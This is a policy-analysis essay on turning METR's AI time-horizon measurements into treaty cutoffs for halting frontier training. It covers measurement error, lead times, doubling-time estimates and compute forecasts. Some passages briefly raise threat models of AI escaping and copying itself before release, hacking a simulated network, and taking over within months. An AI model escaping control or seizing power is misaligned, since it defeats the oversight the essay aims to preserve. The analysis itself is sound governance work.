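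The longer tasks in METR's new suite should reduce sampling error for today's models. But the suite may add error in the human times, since Kinniment and colleagues relied mostly on estimates, which have larger errors than measured times.

### Three rules for one result

A treaty could compare the cutoff with the point estimate or with the top or bottom of the interval. The table shows the result of each rule for Mythos Preview with a 24-hour cutoff. The last column assumes that the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that the interval keeps the same proportions as models improve.

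| Rule | Figure compared with 24 hours | Halt? | When the rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 55 hours | Yes | 4.3 months before this test |
| Point estimate | 16 hours | No | 2.1 months after this test |
| Lower bound | 8.5 hours | No | 5.4 months after this test |

The upper-bound rule is triggered about 9.7 months before the lower-bound rule, and the best horizon grows 6.5-fold in that time. By comparison, raising the cutoff from 24 hours to 30 would delay the trigger by five weeks.

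The point-estimate rule is the easiest to explain, and people already talk about results this way. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes Mythos Preview as completing some tasks of roughly 16 hours, while noting METR's warning about noise. But the rule ignores the width of the interval around the estimate. It would treat two models with estimates of 16 hours alike even if one had an interval from 14 to 18 hours and the other from 8.5 to 55, though only the second could plausibly be over 24 hours.

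### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose the parties could put a cost on each kind of mistake. A false alarm halts training when no model has crossed the cutoff, at cost F. A miss lets training continue when one has, at cost M. If p is the probability that the model is over the cutoff, a halt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. The parties should halt when carrying on costs more:

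p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the parties should halt once the probability that the cutoff has been crossed exceeds 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful, they should halt at about 9%. The upper-bound rule amounts to halting at 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm. The lower-bound rule amounts to waiting until 97.5%, which makes sense if a false alarm is 39 times as harmful as a miss.

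To apply the formula, the parties have to turn METR's interval into a probability. A confidence interval doesn't strictly give one, but a rough approach is to treat the horizon as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. For Mythos Preview, the middle of the interval on the log scale is √(8.5 × 55), or 21.6 hours. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(55 / 8.5) / 3.92, or about 0.48, because a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. The 24-hour cutoff is 0.22 standard deviations above the middle, so the probability that the model is over it is about 41%. On this approximation, the parties should halt if a miss is at least 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

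The 41% is sensitive to several of the errors described above. Each row of this table changes one assumption and repeats the calculation.

| Assumption | Approximate probability that Mythos Preview is over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| METR's interval as published | 41% |
| Same width, but centered on 16 hours | 20% |
| Interval 14% wider, as ErnestScribbler found when human times are uncertain | 42% |
| Horizon 30% lower, METR's rough correction for noisy human times | 17% |
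| Horizon 28% to 47% higher, because failed human attempts count | 62% to 72% |
| A shared error in human times that shifts the horizon 2.3 times down or up | 2% to 94% |

The 20% in the second row is probably too low, since METR gave 16 hours as a minimum. The last row is the most troubling, because nearly any verdict would be defensible if the human times could all be too high, or all too low, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's.

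The parties will not agree on the costs F and M. A state whose companies are ahead loses more from a false alarm than its rival, which may lose nothing. But the parties only need to negotiate one number, the probability at which the halt begins, and disagreement about costs has a fairly small effect on the date. With Mythos Preview's interval, moving from equal costs to a tenfold difference brings the halt forward by 3.3 months, while a shared 2.3-fold error in the human times moves it by 4.3 months in either direction.

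The harm from a mistake also depends on how quickly the parties discover it. A miss lasts until the next test, so frequent testing reduces the harm. When the probability is close to the agreed threshold, the best response may be to test again on reserve tasks that the model has not seen, which is a small burden compared with either mistake. The treaty would need a deadline for the second test, or a party that wanted to keep training could prolong the uncertainty.

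### Testing many models

Each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a treaty uses the point-estimate rule with a 24-hour cutoff, and ten models each have a true horizon of 16 hours. If their measurements vary as much as the Mythos Preview interval implies, each model has about a 20% chance of a measured horizon over the cutoff. The chance that at least one of the ten would wrongly trigger a halt is 89% if the errors are independent and 20% if they are entirely shared. The real figure is somewhere in between, because the models face the same tasks and the same human times, so their errors are partly shared.

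Researchers usually limit false alarms across many tests by demanding stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. This leads to more misses, so it is the wrong approach for a treaty whose parties fear misses more than false alarms.

Asking whether a particular model has crossed the cutoff may also be the wrong question for a clause that halts everyone once any model crosses it. If five models each have a 20% probability of being over 24 hours, and the probabilities are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is. The parties might have good reason to halt even though no single model was likely to be over the cutoff. This combined probability depends on how much error the tests share, so testers would have to estimate it by resampling the same tasks for all the models at once. METR currently resamples separately for each model.

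Repeated tests of one model cause a different problem if a developer can choose among the results. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours has about a 32% chance of a measured horizon under 24 hours. If the developer could run three tests on fresh tasks and keep the lowest result, the chance would rise to 69%. A treaty should therefore count every test that starts and combine the results into one estimate.

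Somebody must also decide which models to test. METR skips some releases because its capacity is limited. That is harmless for a chart of long-run trends, but under a treaty a skipped model might be over the cutoff. The parties could require a test of every model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute.

Testers could also reduce noise by using what they know about other models. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two months of progress would raise the best horizon by about half, to roughly nine hours. A statistician who gave the trend some weight would put Opus 4.6 between nine and 12 hours. That may well be the better estimate, but a treaty should probably leave the trend out of the decision. A rival state could object that the tester had assumed part of the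 answer, and the method would understate a sudden jump in ability, which is what a halt agreement most needs to catch.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Scientists can guard against choosing a convenient method by pre-registering their analysis, which means publishing the plan before they see the results. For a halt agreement, the plan would have to specify the tasks and their human times, the curve, the software version, and how to treat cheating and public tasks. It would also have to specify how many resamples to draw and how to turn them into a probability.

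The plan must also cover cases where the method fails. When METR combined one flexible curve with its correction for noisy human times, some fitted curves never crossed 50% success, so it could not report a 50% horizon for that combination. A treaty should specify whether a missing number counts as above the cutoff, below the cutoff, or an invalid test. Testers could find such problems early by running the complete analysis on simulated results and on old models.

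The parties could choose the curve by an agreed test, such as METR's comparison of how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit, in which the shared-slope version did best. If they ran the test on existing models before signing, they could choose a curve without knowing which state's future models it would favor.

Pre-registration does not protect against plain mistakes, such as METR's penalty, so the parties would need a way to correct one without reopening everything else. One option is to require that a correction apply to every model, past and present, and that statisticians from both sides approve it without seeing which models it moves across the cutoff. The treaty should also specify whether a halt continues while they decide.

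METR publishes analysis code and data that let outsiders check its work, but the data are incomplete. Without the full raw data, Moss had to treat human completion times as known when refitting METR's results in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow. Treaty testers could give each party's statisticians every individual timing and every pass or fail result without revealing the tasks.

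### Who has to prove it

The choice between the upper and lower bounds also determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer has to show that its model is under the cutoff, while under the lower-bound rule, whoever wants the halt has to show that the model is over it.

The burden of proof affects how much each side wants a good test. Mythos Preview's interval extends to about 2.5 times its middle value. With that much noise and a 24-hour cutoff, the upper-bound rule is triggered when the middle value reaches 9.4 hours. If better tests narrowed the interval to 1.5 times the middle value in each direction, the rule would not be triggered until the middle value reached 16 hours. The developer would gain about 2.7 months of training, which would give it a reason to pay for more long tasks and cooperate with the testers.

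The lower-bound rule has the opposite effect. It triggers at 61 hours with Mythos Preview's noise and at 36 hours with the better test, so a developer that helps improve the measurement reaches the trigger 2.7 months earlier. Developers supply the access, the scaffolds and much of the expertise that testers need, so it would be unwise to reward them for imprecise measurements.

This favors putting the burden on developers, but the full upper-bound rule would halt training over a 2.5% chance that a model was over the limit, and governments that doubt the danger would not accept that. A threshold between 10% and 33% is easier to defend and still gives developers a reason to measure well. A 10% threshold is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a 33% threshold is right if it is twice as bad.

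### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after July 1974, when they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the yield of the other's tests by converting the strength of seismic signals recorded far away into kilotons. American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could have measured anywhere from 75 to 300. The interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon is proportionally only a little wider.

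The conversion also contained an error shared by estimates for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. American scientists best understood how signal related to yield at their own site in Nevada. The rock in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves more efficiently, so an explosion there produced a stronger signal than one of the same size in Nevada. Without a large enough adjustment, Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. The dispute over human times is similar, because an error in converting test results into hours could move every model's result in the same direction.

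The two governments made progress by measuring explosions together. In August and September 1988, each measured an explosion at close range at the other's test site. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after the signing. In the meantime, both states had said they would respect the limit and had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

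Before signing a halt agreement, the parties could run similar joint measurements. Each side's staff would test the same few models, and the two sides would then compare results and settle any differences in method. This would show whether they get the same number, but not whether the number is right, because nobody has an instrument that measures a horizon directly, as engineers could measure an explosion at close range.

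The tolerance for small breaches would be harder to copy. A test of 160 kilotons gave the Soviet Union almost no advantage over one of 150, and the explosion was over at once. But people can keep using a model that slightly exceeds a 24-hour cutoff. The parties could safely overlook a slight breach only if they had set the cutoff well below the ability they feared.

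## How far below the feared capability the cutoff must sit

How far the cutoff should sit below the feared capability depends on how much AI improves between the day a model crosses the cutoff and the day training stops. Developers keep working in the meantime, because nobody has tested the model or because governments are still arguing about the result. If the parties set the cutoff at the horizon they feared, the halt would take effect too late.

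### The lead-time rule

Suppose the parties fear a 50% horizon of F hours and set the cutoff at C hours. Let L be the lead time, the number of months from the crossing to an effective halt, and D the doubling time in months. The best horizon doubles L/D times during the lead time, so it has reached C × 2^(L/D) when training stops. The halt is in time if that is no more than F. Dividing by an error margin E, because tests can understate a model's horizon, gives the rule:

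C ≤ F × 2^(−L/D) ÷ E

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a lead time of 12 months, the best agent's horizon doubles 3.3 times, growing about tenfold. Parties that feared agents capable of year-long tasks (2,000 working hours) would therefore need a cutoff near 200 hours, and those that feared month-long tasks (167 hours) would need one near 17 hours. An error margin of two would halve both cutoffs.

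The table leaves out the error margin and gives the highest safe cutoff, in hours, for several lead times and two doubling times.

| Lead time | Feared year, doubling in 3.6 months | Feared month, doubling in 3.6 months | Feared year, doubling in 1.8 months | Feared month, doubling in 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,120 | 94 | 630 | 53 |
| 6 months | 630 | 53 | 198 | 17 |
| 12 months | 198 | 17 | 20 | 1.6 |
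| 15 months | 111 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 |

The best public models now have time horizons near 40 hours (one working week), so they have already passed every cutoff in the table shorter than that. How far the cutoff must sit below the feared capability depends only on the ratio of the lead time L to the doubling time D, so halving the lead time helps as much as halving the speed of progress.

The tenfold factor agrees with the recent record. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours on TH1.1. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the models with a horizon near a working week. That is an elevenfold increase, though METR measured the two models on different suites. A treaty with a cutoff of 3.5 hours and a lead time of 13 months would have stopped training only once agents could do week-long tasks.

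The rule treats growth as smooth, but horizons rise in steps as new models arrive. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was double the previous record, when the trend predicted a rise of about 50%. A jump that far above the trend shortens the lead time by more than six weeks, so the error margin has to cover jumps as well as faulty measurements.

### How long a halt takes

A model crosses the cutoff inside a company, where outsiders may not know it exists. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covered three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, so Anthropic had kept the oldest in-house for more than three months. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would nearly double over that period. If testers saw only released models, the parties would lose those months before the first test began.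 METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max concentrated on development before release because a model can help automate AI research, or escape and copy itself, before any customer has used it.

METR usually takes one to two weeks to test a model when its test suite is ready. But METR warns that it may not publish a measurement until some time after a model's release, and its update using the new suite came out 11 weeks after Astra's launch. If the suite is saturated, testers must first build a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

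METR can publish a result within about a week, as it did after finishing its work at Anthropic on 29 October. But its review of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February did not come out until May (METR, 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. By the time the review came out, METR's chart included Claude Mythos Preview, which has a longer horizon than Opus 4.6.

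There is little evidence on how long a decision takes. Anthropic has its own limit on how much AI may speed up its research. In August the company said it was below that limit, and about three months later it said it had crossed it. It was judging its own limit with full access to its own data, so rival states would probably need longer, unless the treaty made the halt automatic.

No government has ever had to stop frontier training worldwide, so any estimate of how long compliance would take is a guess. A company can end a training run in minutes, but other states need to confirm that it has done so. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, unless a system like the one in MIRI's draft agreement already kept them in declared facilities.

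| Stage | Prepared parties | Unprepared parties | Basis for the longer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed progress | 0 (testers see models during training) | 3.5 months | Anthropic's oldest unreleased model |
| Testing | 2 weeks | 2.5 months | From Astra's launch to METR's update |
| Reporting | 1 week | 3 months | METR's review of Anthropic's February report |
| Decision | 2 weeks (assumed) | 3 months | Anthropic and its own limit |
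| Compliance | 1 month (assumed) | 3 months (assumed) | None |
| **Total** | **about 2 months** | **15 months** | |

A lead time of 12 months is therefore reasonable for parties that are only partly prepared. Most of the difference between the columns comes from work that governments could do in advance. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (March 2025) urged the US government to prepare rules for reporting large training runs, outside oversight of safety plans, and stronger security above some level of capability.

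### Estimates of the doubling time

Published doubling times vary mostly because researchers measure the trend from different starting years. The last column of the table shows the cutoff under the rule for a feared horizon of one year, with a lead time of 12 months and no error margin.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 606 hours |
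| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 550 hours |
| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 290 hours |
| METR, TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 196 hours |
| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 117 hours |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | METR's chart up to then | about 4 months | 250 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | Models up to GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months | 198 hours |

METR published the three TH1.1 estimates together in January 2026. Someone who wanted a higher cutoff could get one almost five times as high by choosing the longest window instead of the shortest. The four-month figure comes from an Anthropic paper on AI systems that build their successors, and the 3.6-month figure comes from Faisal, who reports METR's November update.

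Trends fitted to recent data have predicted progress better than trends fitted to longer periods. In its 2025 letter, METR extrapolated the trend since 2019 and expected agents to handle month-long tasks within five years, by early 2030. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will do so around the middle of 2027, and a government that had planned around the letter would have nearly three years less to prepare than it expected.

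A short window contains fewer models, so chance has more effect on the estimated doubling time. Lee, writing in April, could not tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. The parties should still prefer the shorter window, because they lose some months of training if the estimate is too short, but the halt may come after the harm if it is too long.

The doubling time may also shrink during the lead time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the best horizon would grow 14-fold in a year instead of tenfold, and the cutoff for a feared horizon of one work-year would drop from 198 hours to 139. If each doubling took 20% less time, the cutoff would drop to 66 hours. All future doublings would then fit within 18 months, so no cutoff could protect parties that needed longer than that to stop. Chips and experiments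 would limit growth long before then, but a slow response is still much more dangerous if progress is speeding up.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for such a speed-up is METR's 11-week study. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests.

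METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to the newest internal models, and notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. According to 80,000 Hours, METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast as before.

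METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

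Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions make the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason would also apply to a treaty, because inspectors might need the same information that would help their own country's companies catch up.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the public scores that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. He allows for the fact that Mythos came from a much larger training run, since larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on the scores, which were just the part of its evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence strengthened its belief in the doubling. Outsiders cannot see that evidence to settle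 the disagreement, and a rival state would have no reason to take METR's word.

Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR accepts that catching up could explain the result, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models less to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge METR's result with public data but ended up convinced by it. METR also concedes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

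The study does not justify halving METR's doubling time of 3.6 months to account for a doubled pace of progress. That figure already includes models released after October 2025, so halving it would count part of the acceleration twice. It would also lower the cutoff for a feared time horizon of one work-year from about 200 hours to about 20.

The trend in horizons also follows the best model from any company. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its own pace could double while the frontier sped up much less. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the whole frontier since late 2024.

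Converting index points into hours adds more uncertainty. Naam used a rule of five points per doubling of the 80% horizon. Under that rule, a pace of 14 points a year gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year gives 3.7 months. If the whole frontier moved at 1.9 times Epoch AI's pace, the doubling time would be 2.3 months, and the cutoff for a feared horizon of one year would be about 50 hours. But longer tasks may depend more on judgment, and each further doubling would then take more than five points.

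Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no similar acceleration on a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR's suite resembles the tasks on which progress accelerated, so growth in time horizons may well accelerate too. A doubling time of 3.6 months is best for choosing the cutoff, and 1.8 months for testing whether a proposed clause would still work if horizons grew faster than expected.

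### Cutoffs that models have already passed

A treaty signed in mid-2025 would have been triggered by now with almost any cutoff up to a working week. The table gives the first model that METR measured above each cutoff. The last column multiplies the cutoff by ten to show the time horizon agents could reach if unprepared parties stopped a year after the cutoff was crossed.

| Cutoff | First model above it | METR's result | Horizon after a 12-month lead time |
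|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | GPT-5, 2.3 hours | August 2025 | 20 hours |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 hours | December 2025 | 40 hours |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | February 2026 | 80 hours |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | May 2026 | 160 hours |
| 40 hours | GPT-6 Astra and others, about a week | November 2026 | 400 hours |

Before GPT-5, the record time horizon was 1 hour 50 minutes, set by xAI's Grok 4, according to tdko. Parties that need a year to stop and fear a horizon below about 400 hours (ten weeks of work) needed to start stopping before now.

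Anthropic set itself a numeric limit on research acceleration and then crossed it. The limit is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR analysed the company's private numbers and got 1.97.

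Nobody could have shown from the index alone which side of the limit the company was on, because the interval around a similar estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Soon after METR's report, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the limit, judging by the current pace and what it expected of its next models. It announced no measures in response and said only that it was evaluating the implications. A treaty could face the same problem after a crossing is measured, since Anthropic had written the limit and knew what it had promised to do there, but still had no public plan.

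METR has used a form of lead time in its own work. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development was very unlikely to reach the early signs of the main threats it assesses without a dramatic break in the trend. In November 2025 it extended this judgment to the next six months. At the present doubling time, horizons roughly triple in that period. Six months would be enough for well-prepared parties to act, but unprepared ones would still be negotiating when it ended.

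### Which horizon is dangerous

The rule calculates a cutoff from a feared horizon, but people must choose that horizon by other means. A month and a year are round numbers, and people who have studied the same evidence disagree about whether either is right.

After METR's study, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for an AI that outperforms people at AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Mowshowitz's later post on timelines, which collects these reactions, reports that researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

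The trend can convert these forecasters' dates into horizons. The best 50% horizon would be about 70 hours in three months and about 400 in 12 months, so someone who expects loss of control between those dates in effect fears a horizon of between two and ten weeks of work. With a lead time of 12 months, the cutoff would have to be between seven and 40 hours. That is at or below the present frontier, so on this view a conditional halt would take effect immediately.

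METR's study gives a further reason to fear fairly short horizons. Anthropic's speed-up seems to have begun in October 2025, when the best model METR had measured could do tasks of two to four hours. If AI research began to speed itself up at that level, a horizon of a year looks much too high to mark the point of danger. But people directed the work throughout, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them. The horizon at which agents could run the research without people may be far longer.

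Tests on ordinary work support a higher cutoff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can evidently have a week-long horizon on METR's suite and still work below that standard. If the gap between the suite and real work stays this wide, a model with a measured horizon of a year might still be unable to replace a research team.

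A feared horizon of about a month seems the more prudent choice for a treaty concerned with AI research, given how early the speed-up at Anthropic began, but the evidence is weak and reasonable governments could differ by a factor of ten. At least they can calculate what their choice implies. Turned around, the rule gives the longest lead time that is still affordable:

L = D × log₂(F ÷ (E × present horizon))

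| Feared horizon | Longest lead time, no error margin | With an error margin of two | With an error margin of two, doubling in 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 7.4 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 17 months | 8 months |

If companies hold models three or four months ahead of the public frontier, the parties have to subtract that lead from every figure in the second and third columns. Parties that fear a one-month time horizon would then have almost no time left, even with the full set of preparations, and would have to agree on a halt now or risk missing the date.

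### The cost of an early cutoff

An obvious objection to such low cutoffs is that they stop work on systems that have done no serious harm. A cutoff with a lead time of 12 months takes effect a year before the trend reaches the feared horizon. If the parties need only three months to stop, training ends with the best horizon at about 350 hours, far below the 2,000 they feared, and they give up nine months of progress unnecessarily.

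Those months are valuable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In the past year, AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for 87 years, and Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. METR wrote in its 2025 letter that delaying a system that clearly lacks dangerous capabilities delays its benefits, while discovering such capabilities late leaves a system unsecured for longer.

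Present systems are also weak at AI research, the area that most worries supporters of a halt. The best models gained only 1% to 1.5% in METR's NanoGPT speedrun test, and OpenAI's agents succeed in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should halt training because of agents that fail most of these tasks.

However, a halt on training does not take away existing models. OpenAI's researchers would keep their current agents and lose only the better ones that would have replaced them. If the trend is right, those better agents are also the ones the parties fear, so their benefits and dangers would arrive together.

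Current frontier systems can already do harm in some fields. In the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. Its successor GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed about 15 hours and $168. The tested models lacked the safeguards of the public versions, but thieves who stole the weights could remove those safeguards too. Models went from never breaking in to nearly always doing so in a few months, while the measured time horizon rose along its usual trend. A low cutoff on the time horizon would leave some margin for abilities that appear this suddenly, though a separate hacking test would detect hacking ability more directly.

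The parties could let training continue longer by using two cutoffs. They would start the slow work of declaring chips, admitting inspectors and building longer tests when a model crossed the lower cutoff, and halt training when one crossed the higher. If this preparation cut the lead time from 12 months to three, parties that feared a year-long horizon could start preparing at 200 hours and halt at about 1,100, which would give developers nine more months of training. The best public models would reach the lower cutoff in about eight months.

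The same design fails if the feared horizon is a month. The preparation cutoff would be 17 hours, which models passed months ago. The halt would come at 94 hours, a little over four months from now, but parties that started preparing today would need about nine months.

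## Predicting the horizon before a model is trained

Testers can measure a time horizon only once they have a model to run, so a model that crosses a cutoff already exists by the time anyone finds out. It may also be far over the cutoff, because one large training run can skip the range in which the parties meant to act. Suppose a developer has a model with a 50% horizon of 30 hours and trains a successor the same way with ten times the compute. One published estimate of how horizon grows with compute would put the successor at about 85 hours, and nobody would have tested a model near 40 hours.

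To forbid that run, the parties need to forecast the model's horizon before training starts. They could extrapolate the trend, calculate from the planned compute, convert a score on a general index, or test the model while it is still training. The first three methods can be checked against GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of about a working week according to Faisal's report of METR's November update. The forecasts below start from GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025, 13 months before Astra. They assume that the working week is also a 50% horizon.

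### Extending the trend

A trend forecast needs only the release dates and measured horizons of past models. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best horizon and extends it to the new model's expected release date. The three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 give very different forecasts for Astra.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
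| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 29 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 77 hours |

The middle forecast came closest to 40 hours, but nobody could have known that in January. The forecasts from the first two trends were well below a 40-hour cutoff, so Astra would have been allowed to proceed under either. The third was above the cutoff and would have led to a halt.

A trend also gives the same forecast for every model due in a given month, however many chips the developer uses, because it describes the leading company rather than a particular training run. An inspector therefore could not use it to tell a risky application from a harmless one.

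Trends can also break. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Nine months after the break, a forecast from the old trend would have been too high by 0.10, which is more than the 0.08 difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

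The break may be partly an artifact. Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data, according to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The horizon trend showed no such break over the same months, so a sudden change in pretraining does not translate directly into a change in horizons.

### Predicting from training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the idea that a model's horizon Y depends on its effective compute. That is its training compute C multiplied by A, a number for how good the training algorithms are. They argue that the relation is a power law:

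log Y = α + γ (log A + log C)

Here α is a constant, and γ is roughly the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1%. The estimate of γ, about 0.45, comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because A is nearly the same within a family. At that value, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

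A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for models whose size did not suit the amount of training data raised this to 95%. The evidence is still thin, with 30 data points from two families, and most of the horizons are conversions from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

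To forecast the whole frontier, they also need a rule for how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When compute grows at a steady rate, A and the horizon both grow at rates proportional to it, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. With researchers' labor added to the model, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

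Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. They forecast a month-long 50% horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. They also forecast that a week-long horizon would arrive two years later than the simple trend implied, which was about 2028. METR's update puts models at a week-long horizon in autumn 2026. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario illustrative, and its main fault is that it uses the growth rate from 2018 to 2025, which was already out of date.

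The robustness check is more worrying for a treaty. Refitting the data with a line that could bend raised the explained variation only from 95% to 97%, but it increased the predicted time until a week-long horizon from two years to seven.

As another check, if horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, and γ is 0.45, then effective compute must be growing about 160-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so better algorithms would have to contribute a further factor of 32 to 40. Their own estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Either algorithms are now improving about ten times as fast as that estimate, or γ is higher for frontier models, or much of the gain comes from something the formula leaves out.

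Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not labor, limits progress in algorithms. They point out that this rules out a loop in which AI improves AI without more chips. Many supporters of a halt fear that loop, so the formula would fail in the case that matters most to them.

### Ability added after the main run

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's time horizon, partly because developers no longer put most of their effort into one big training run. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker agent, so a compute limit set between the two would have stopped only the weaker model.

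OpenAI's loss figures show the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. Lee gives GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes and implies about six hours for GPT-5.2, so the horizon grew about 90-fold while the loss barely changed. Mowshowitz credits reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which taught the models to reason step by step. Scaffolds can then add more ability without further training.

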